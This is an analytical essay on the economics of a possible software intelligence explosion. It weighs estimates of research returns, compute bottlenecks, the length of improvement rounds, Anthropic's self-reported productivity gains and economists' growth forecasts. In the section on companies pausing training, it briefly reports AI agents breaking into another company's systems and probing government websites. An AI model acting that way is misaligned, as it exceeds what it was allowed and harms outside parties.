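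The ratio λ/β therefore has to be above 1. If it is 1.2, each doubling of research effort eventually makes software about 2.3 times as efficient, which is more than enough to double research effort again. If it is 0.8, software becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows down. Davidson and colleagues assumed a ratio of exactly 1 for software in their threshold calculation.

### Chess engines and other software

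Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) made the most detailed estimate in *Estimating Idea Production*, using data on the open-source chess engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They calculated the engine's efficiency from its playing strength, since doubling the computer's speed adds about 100 rating points. They measured research effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day to try out changes.

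Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so a quick estimate of λ/β is 55/23, or 2.4. This assumes that both had settled into steady growth. Erdil and colleagues therefore also fitted the whole ideas production function to 255 measurements of efficiency, allowing for random shocks and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when developers added a neural network. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, a ratio of 0.83. At that ratio, 23% growth in tests can sustain only 19% growth in efficiency, so much of the 55% must have come from early gains that were easier to find.

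If AI research worked the same way, progress on a fixed stock of computers would slow very gradually. B would be −0.08, and each doubling of efficiency would lower the growth rate by about 6%. After a thousandfold improvement, software would still be improving at more than half its initial rate. Given the standard error of 0.15, the ratio could also be slightly above 1, in which case progress would gradually speed up.

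Erdil and colleagues had much less data on four other kinds of software. For each, they had one average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people who had published on the subject. They started from a very wide range of possible ratios and calculated how far this information narrowed it.

Karthik Tadepalli collects further estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the speed of software progress in several fields with the growth of research inputs and finds ratios between 1 and 4. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the ratio for language models and for computer vision.

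| Software | λ/β | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
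| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several fields | – | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours a runaway, but the only one below 1 is based on by far the most data. In chess, the shortcut of dividing growth rates gave almost three times the result of the full calculation. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 comes from a similar division, and if it is too high by the same factor, the corrected range would be roughly 0.3 to 1.4. For the other four kinds of software, the shortcut and the full calculation give closer results, but the full calculation uses only a single rate of improvement for each, which is little information for correcting the shortcut.

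The high figure for SAT solvers also has a weak basis. An experiment with old and new solvers on old and new computers found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this result with Moore's law to infer that the solvers' efficiency doubled every two years. The ratio is high because, on their figures, the number of researchers grew by only about 8% a year.

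### Staff and computers multiplied together

Estimating λ and β separately requires research effort to vary independently of technology. If both rise at steady rates, we learn only the ratio λ/β. This is a serious problem in the American data that gave a β of 3.1. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues consider 67 years of figures worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The data alone can't even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Few people would believe it had none, but the usual estimate of λ/β for the economy depends on assuming that it had some.

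For AI, the greater difficulty is deciding what to count as research effort. Companies hired more researchers and bought more computers in the same years, and both probably contributed to progress. Tadepalli reports that Ho and Whitfill found OpenAI's staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, while spending on computing power grew 3.7-fold. An AI researcher usually has to train a model to test a new idea, so part of the progress we attribute to researchers may be due to the extra computers.

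Counting computing power for experiments as research effort, alongside research staff, can reverse the answer. If software efficiency grows by 92% a year, the central figure in Tadepalli's paper, and research staff grows by 86%, as he estimates, then λ/β is 92/86, or 1.07. (Growth rates for AI here are continuously compounded, so 92% means an increase of about 2.5-fold.) If we also count computing power, weighted by its share of research spending (about two thirds), effort grew by 115% a year and the ratio is 0.80.

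The measure of efficiency has a similar problem. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. It accounted for an efficiency gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model, and a factor of only 2.6 was independent of size. If most past software gains depended on companies training ever larger models, we can't assume that they would continue at the same rate on a fixed stock of computers.

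### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Suppose an AI company suddenly gains a million AI researchers but no additional computers for experiments. The researchers could plan each experiment more carefully, choose more promising ones and learn more from small tests. But they would eventually have to try their ideas on large models, and would then have to wait for computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the dispute through σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between researchers and computing power. With computing power fixed and AI able to do everything a human researcher does, they derive a different condition for a runaway in each case:

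| σ | What more researchers achieve | Condition for a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | They can make up for missing experiments | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | They help, but only in proportion to labour's weight in research | labour's weight × λ > β |
| Below 1 | Effort approaches a ceiling, however many there are | β below zero |

In the middle row, if labour's weight is one third, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%, and λ/β has to be above 3. The condition in the last row is even stricter, because ideas would have to get easier to find as technology advances. Progress could then speed up even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, so in practice a σ below 1 would rule out a runaway from software alone.

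They estimate σ from how AI companies responded to price changes. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily substitute computing power for researchers, they should have bought much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year.

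When they use the total computing power available for research, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). For every 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. On this estimate, researchers are a good substitute for computing power, and whether progress runs away depends on the usual comparison of λ with β.

Their second calculation accounts for the growth in model size. A test on a model of the latest size takes far more computing power than it did ten years ago, so more computing power doesn't necessarily mean more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide the computing power for research by the amount needed to train the company's current models, which gives the number of experiments the company could run at full scale. The price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, and the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a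 standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither version is clearly right. If total computing power were the correct input, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This counts against the optimistic version. However, the pessimistic version has worse data. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of what the companies use for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-scale experiments therefore never changes in their data. A company that runs the same number of experiments whatever they cost looks like a company that can't replace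 them, so the assumption pushes the estimate towards zero.

Whitfill and Wu also tried several variations. The optimistic σ falls to 1.49 if they use only data from 2020 onwards, or to 0.89 if they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a fixed number of computers would limit research if σ were 0.89 and not if it were 1.49.

The dispute would be easier to settle if we knew how much researchers can learn from small models. Suppose they can predict a large model's behaviour from tests at a thousandth of its size. A company could then run a thousand useful experiments with the computing power needed for one full-size test. If this factor stays constant, it doesn't change the conditions in the table, because it raises the number of experiments only once. But AI researchers who kept getting better at drawing conclusions from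 small tests could keep raising that number, even on the same computers. Neither calculation includes this possibility.

The estimate for chess doesn't help here, because it measures research effort by the number of tests rather than people. It measures how progress responds to more experiments, which a company with fixed computers can't easily run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two other ways computing power could limit progress, since a company also needs it to run its AI researchers and to train the models they design.

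### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* replaces the comparison of λ and β with two conditions that must both hold for runaway progress. AI has to become cheaper to run on research tasks it can already do, and it has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

If AI only became cheaper, the tasks that still needed people would be weak links that eventually limited research. If it only became more capable, the same computers would have to cover more and more tasks. The company would still have the same number of AI researchers, and a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress when ideas get harder to find.

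Tadepalli tests the first condition by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff, which gives the 1.07 above. His figure for efficiency growth, 92% a year, is a weighted average of four estimates. The one with the most weight, 117% a year, comes from the falling price of answering a set of graduate-level science questions with freely available models, after he removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Two others, for training language models and for computer vision, are 99% and 92%. The fourth, only 9% a year, is the part of past progress that did not depend on the size of the model. Without the fourth estimate, the average would be 108% and the ratio 1.26. If only the fourth were correct, the ratio would be 0.1.

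The second condition is harder to test, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks and the date when AI learned to do each of them. Tadepalli works instead from the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person needs. He converts it into a rate of automation as follows:

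1. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, or grown by 193% a year.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power for training. Software alone therefore accounts for growth of about 89% a year.
3. Long tasks make up a limited share of all work. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. At the pace in step 2, the human share shrinks by 116% a year at a continuous rate, which means it falls by about two thirds every year.
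4. With a σ of 0.61 between tasks, this raises the ceiling that the human tasks place on research by 116/(1 − 0.61), or about 297% a year.
5. Research staff grew by 86% a year, so the ratio is 297/86, or 3.45.

This is far above the required 1, but step 3 depends on a small sample. Tadepalli estimates how work is spread over long tasks from the 15 tasks in METR's set that took people more than four hours. The ratio falls to about 1.4 if he includes all tasks over one hour or if σ is zero, and to about 0.5 if both changes apply.

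METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, because they have a clear goal and a computer can usually score the result. Ord points out that the time horizon could even become infinite without AI becoming as intelligent as a person. An infinite horizon would only show that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

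To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew values for all six inputs at random from plausible ranges, 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws and the capability condition in 85%. Both held in 49%, and in those draws a runaway occurred. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates and much of the data is poor.

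Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. A runaway occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better measurements of how quickly AI becomes more efficient at a fixed level of performance would therefore do more to settle the question than better measurements of any other input.

The 49% figure could be too high or too low. The model leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of computers would prevent a runaway. If we count experiments as part of research effort, as in the calculation that gave 0.80, the central estimate fails the efficiency condition. The model also assumes that some research tasks will always need people, and it treats AI with much better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient. Both assumptions could make a runaway look less likely than it is.

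### Does each round of improvement get shorter?

If all the conditions hold and AI progress does speed itself up, the equation dy/dt = k·y^(1+B) always leads to a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that this conclusion depends on the form of the equation and on the assumption that every improvement helps with the next one immediately.

Let the speed of progress be any function of the level reached so far, so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these waiting times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

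t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

If the sum is finite, A becomes infinite at time t*. If the sum is infinite, A grows forever but stays finite at every point in time. For f(A) = A² with A₀ = 1, the sum is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time.

If dA/dt = A·log A, A grows faster than any exponential, but the doubling times still add up to infinity. The growth rate is log A, which rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take roughly a half, a third and a quarter of a year. Four doublings take 2.1 years, eleven take 3, and it takes more than 12,000 to pass ten years. On a hyperbola with B = 1 and the same first doubling time, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years.

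Ord suggests that such growth could arise if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the others share their findings. With A researchers, progress might then be proportional to A·log A. But even a small β could make growth slower than exponential again, so he would treat this case as minor if improvement were continuous.

In reality, progress comes in rounds. AI researchers design a better system, the company trains and tests it, and the new system then starts work on its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. Suppose each round takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after three months, 6 after six months and 42 after nine. After a year and a half it is about 10 trillion, but it is still finite, as it is at every date. In the continuous version of the same rule, A becomes infinite after three months, when it has only doubled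 in the version with rounds.

No rule for the size of the improvements can change this. With rounds of three months there are only 40 rounds in ten years, and 40 finite improvements add up to something finite. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a limited time, so the rounds have to get shorter. In the right half of this table, each round takes half as long as the one before:

| Rounds completed | Total time, rounds of three months | Total time, rounds that halve | Length of the latest halving round |
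|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.5 months | 6.5 weeks |
| 4 | 1 year | 5.6 months | 11 days |
| 10 | 2.5 years | just under 6 months | 4 hours |
| 20 | 5 years | 6 months, less 15 seconds | 15 seconds |

The infinitely many halving rounds add up to six months, so the improvements can be quite small. If each round adds just 1 to A, A passes every number before the six months are over. But the rounds have to shrink fast enough. If they take 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, their length approaches zero but their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity.

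The last column shows why Ord doubts that a true singularity is possible. In the twentieth round, a company would have to design, train and test a new AI system in 15 seconds. Some loops are already that fast, such as an AI agent rewriting its own instructions and tools, but Ord expects the gains from them to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. AI could shorten these times considerably, but each probably has a minimum.

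Ord finds it plausible that the rounds will reach such a minimum while each one still improves AI by the same percentage. In that case, an explosion might begin with growth speeding up as AI shortened the rounds. Once the rounds were as short as they could get, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate. It would eventually fade as AI approached some limit on what software can achieve with the available data and hardware.

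Progress could be fast even without a singularity. If rounds of improvement shortened to a week but no further, and each one doubled the efficiency of AI, efficiency would double 52 times in a year. Ord also notes that AI could be dangerous without any lasting acceleration. If it made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would still bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

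On Ord's analysis, a runaway is harder to recognise from early data. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, we would infer hyperbolic growth from the economic models, but the same figures also fit a curve that outgrows every exponential without ever reaching infinity. Even a λ/β reliably above 1 would show only that progress was speeding up over the range we had measured. To judge how far the acceleration could go, we would also need to know how quickly the rounds were getting shorter and how short they could become. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take.

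## Is AI speeding up research yet?

AI now writes most of the code at some of the companies that build it, and their research is faster as a result. Faster research leads to better AI, which can speed up research further. In the most careful estimate so far, this feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for AI progress to keep speeding up by itself, but the estimate relies on a staff survey and several rough averages.

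The estimate comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff, computing power and other outside inputs. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*.

### Once around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of tests into one score. They then follow the feedback through three links and express the strength of each as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

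1. **Research effort improves software.** This elasticity is λ/β, the ratio that decides whether software research can run away. They set it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year.
2. **Better software makes AI more capable.** In past models, each doubling of the computing power used for training went with a score about 4.5 points higher. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. For a small change, the gain is 0.065 points for every 1%, which gives an elasticity of 6.5.
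3. **More capable AI adds to research effort.** Nobody has measured this link well, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. If the first two are 1 and 6.5, the third has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research at Anthropic, Claude's developer, about 15% more productive.

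Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers more productive overall. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's researchers have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% a point.

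At 9% per point, a doubling of software efficiency adds 4.5 points and raises research effort by about 48%. That eventually makes software 48% more efficient, so the next round is smaller and the feedback fades. The product of the three links is 0.56. For the product to reach 1, researchers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over those 16 points.

### How solid are the two numbers?

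The 15% depends heavily on how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which researchers estimated in 2024 for the main stage of training. They also list other estimates, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9% a point |
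|---|---|---|
| × 2.5 (main training stage, largest models) | 18% | 0.47 |
| × 3 (their choice) | 15% | 0.56 |
| × 3.5 (whole development process) | 13% | 0.64 |
| × 10 (whole process, Anson Ho's 2026 estimate) | 7% | 1.18 |

If Ho is right, the feedback is already strong enough. But research effort may also be growing by more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

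The 9% is probably too high as an average. The fourfold gain comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, who compared their output using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true gain was probably somewhat lower. The poll was also about a different model from the one used to calculate the 16-point gap.

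Research needs computers as well as people, which is a larger problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If we give labour that weight, making everyone four times as productive raises total research effort by only 59%. The gain is then about 3% a point, far below the threshold.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now helps research more than earlier ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%, enough to pass the threshold.

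*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the gains are below the threshold but that newer systems are likely approaching it. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the paper cites Cunningham and colleagues for this conclusion, so it isn't independent confirmation.

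### Eight times the code

Anthropic has published more about AI's role in its own research than most companies. The figures in this table are all self-reported:

| Measure at Anthropic | Gain | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | × 8 | Second quarter of 2026 with 2024 |
| Researchers' estimate of their own output | × 4 | With and without AI, March 2026 |
| Speed of AI research as a whole | below × 2 | With and without AI, August 2026 |

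The gains from AI are smaller when the measure is closer to actual progress. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its programs in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

The last row comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI.

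Staff can be four times as productive without research going even twice as fast. If labour's weight is one third, fourfold productivity makes research 1.6 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an eightfold gain. Anthropic has claimed that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that research would go twice as fast if AI sped up people's work about fivefold. Redwood doubts that the fourfold gain is real, but would expect very advanced AI much sooner if it were.

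In September 2026, Anthropic introduced another measure, its R&D Automation Index. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or does large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the measured work, but it doesn't yet do any of it alone.

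IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July records into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. An obvious weakness is that Anthropic used its own product to judge how much that product does, but the method can still reveal a trend.

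The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

### Has AI progress itself sped up?

Capabilities started to grow faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The pace has changed little since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

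This looks like a single change to a faster trend. The speed-up came ten months before Claude Code, so coding agents can't have caused it. The index is calibrated as a logarithm of capability, so a steady yearly gain in points means exponential growth. If growth had become hyperbolic, the yearly gain should be rising.

We can use the calibration to estimate how much of the trend came from computing power. The computing power behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add 9 to 10.5 points a year. Software that improves threefold a year would add about 7 more. Together they would add 16 to 17.5 points a year, slightly more than the index has risen. Computing power accounts for a little under three fifths of that total, and software would not have to improve any faster than it did before coding agents to account for the rest. This division is rough because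 companies have published little about the computing power they've used for training since 2024.

Other measures look more dramatic. Anthropic says METR's time horizon now doubles every four months, down from every seven. But Mythos Preview has reached the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure, so it is hard to tell whether the trend is still getting faster.

Mythos Preview also scored unusually well on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asks whether this was the start of a faster trend, but notes that the model seems to be larger than its predecessors. If extra computing power caused the jump, progress may slow again once computing power returns to its usual rate of growth. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the same possibility. Todd thinks AI has helped researchers noticeably,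 but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He recalculated Mythos Preview's score to match Epoch's public figures and got a smaller jump, although *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says his graph may contain errors. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September 2026, Naam also interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, we would most expect to see it on research tasks.

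The money available for computing power has clearly accelerated. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. Yearly growth rose from 3.1-fold to 4.7-fold, and then to an annualised 7.5-fold. Here the growth rate has risen with revenue, with a B of about 0.2.

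If extended, that curve would reach infinite revenue in late 2028, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast. Todd points out that the recent acceleration came from Anthropic, whose growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Faster revenue growth can still speed up AI research by paying for more chips, even if AI contributes little to the research itself.

The newest outside assessment also leaves this question open. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

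METR's finding is consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. METR compared two years, during which staff and computing power also grew, while Anthropic compared research with and without AI. So the doubling shows that progress accelerated, but not necessarily that the acceleration sustains itself. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, and that development could accelerate further. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

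### More code, slightly more software

AI can increase activity much more than it increases results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), adds that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

The weak links from the bottleneck models can explain a gap of this size. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and every other step takes as long as before, companies can make 30% more releases. Even instant coding would increase releases by only 56%.

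At Anthropic, staff attention is increasingly the bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents working directly with employees worked six hours for every hour of human work. Even employees outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* likewise reports that checking code has become the constraint.

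The gains differ widely between jobs. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives the increases per employee between December 2025 and May 2026:

| Output per employee | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes by engineers | × 5.1 |
| Contracts processed by legal staff | × 3.1 |
| Sales closed by salespeople | × 1.7 |
| People hired by recruiters | × 1.4 |

Salespeople and recruiters have to wait for customers and applicants to decide, which may be why their output rose least. Researchers similarly have to wait for experiments and training runs.

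Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted AI tools, so hiring more productive people is unlikely to explain Anthropic's whole increase. The finding is weaker evidence that the tools caused all of it, because the engineers who expected to benefit most may have adopted them first.

### Can AI come up with new ideas?

Fast coding would matter more if AI could also supply some of the ideas, and the strongest evidence that it can comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge which results are important.

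If even a modest share of these results hold up, AI can clearly produce new knowledge. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. Good results are harder to recognise in most other fields.

Tests in AI research have given mixed results. In one project, Anthropic asked agents to find out how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. The method they found didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

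Agents did worse when they had no score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, and the authors may have been strict, but the results fit the view that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what counts as a good answer.

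AI's judgement may be improving as well. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview the following April 64% of the time. Anthropic chose only moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do.

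Even when AI finds good ideas, it may run out of them quickly. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. METR ran a similar test on NanoGPT, a training program that people compete to make faster, and Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. People's progress slowed much less as spending rose.

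This could produce a *growth spurt* instead of a lasting acceleration. The feedback could exceed the threshold for a while, then fall below it once AI had found the improvements it was good at finding.

### What the national figures show

National statistics show no research boom. American total factor productivity grew by 0.8% in 2025, below the average of about 1.2% since 1950. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than 0.5% a year.

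These figures are good evidence against a large effect on the whole economy up to 2025, but we can learn little from them about AI research. The AI industry is still small relative to the economy, and coding agents became much more capable in 2026. Companies also need time to turn a discovery into higher output.

AI research could accelerate without much effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that help improve AI software from the broad skills that most jobs require. An AI extremely good at mathematics and programming might keep improving its own software but be little help in a hospital or on a building site. The acceleration would then show up late in national productivity, if at all.

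### Companies that stop their own training

The growth models assume that companies use better AI for research as soon as they have it, but in 2026 some chose not to. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions that OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until late August. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, after agents probed government websites. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

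Political resistance can slow development too. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

A single two-week pause doesn't weaken the feedback. But if each more capable model needs longer safety checks before it can work on its successor, the rounds of improvement get longer, which would rule out a singularity according to Ord's analysis.

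## What do economists and AI researchers expect?

Most economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 and growth to stay close to its recent rate. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. It described three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

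- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It does half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

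An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios leave open how widely companies use it.

Economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39% on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Karger and colleagues then asked how fast the American economy would grow, both overall and if AI progress turned out to be rapid. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth:

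| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Forecasts for the moderate scenario fall between the overall forecasts and those for the rapid scenario. Even with rapid progress, no group's median growth forecast is above 4% for the late 2020s, and only those of the AI experts and the public are above 4% for the late 2040s. American output grew by about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, so economists expect growth with AI that can do most human work to be slower than in the post-war boom. In the growth models without bottlenecks, that much automation would be far more than enough to cause runaway growth.

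A median forecast can fail to reflect a small chance of extremely fast growth. Someone who saw a 14% chance of 30% growth and otherwise expected 2.5% would have a median forecast of 2.5% but an average forecast of over 6%. But few of the economists seem to think this way. Even in the rapid scenario, the typical economist saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s.

Their overall forecast of 2.5% growth is above the official American and OECD projections for the late 2040s, which are 1.3% and 1.6%. Those projections are low partly because the population is ageing, so the 2.5% forecast already includes a sizeable contribution from something new.

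The sample is small. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met the criteria. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, which made little difference, but they couldn't adjust for how interested people were in AI. The survey also ended before AI agents took over most of the coding at some AI companies.

### Acemoglu's 0.07 points

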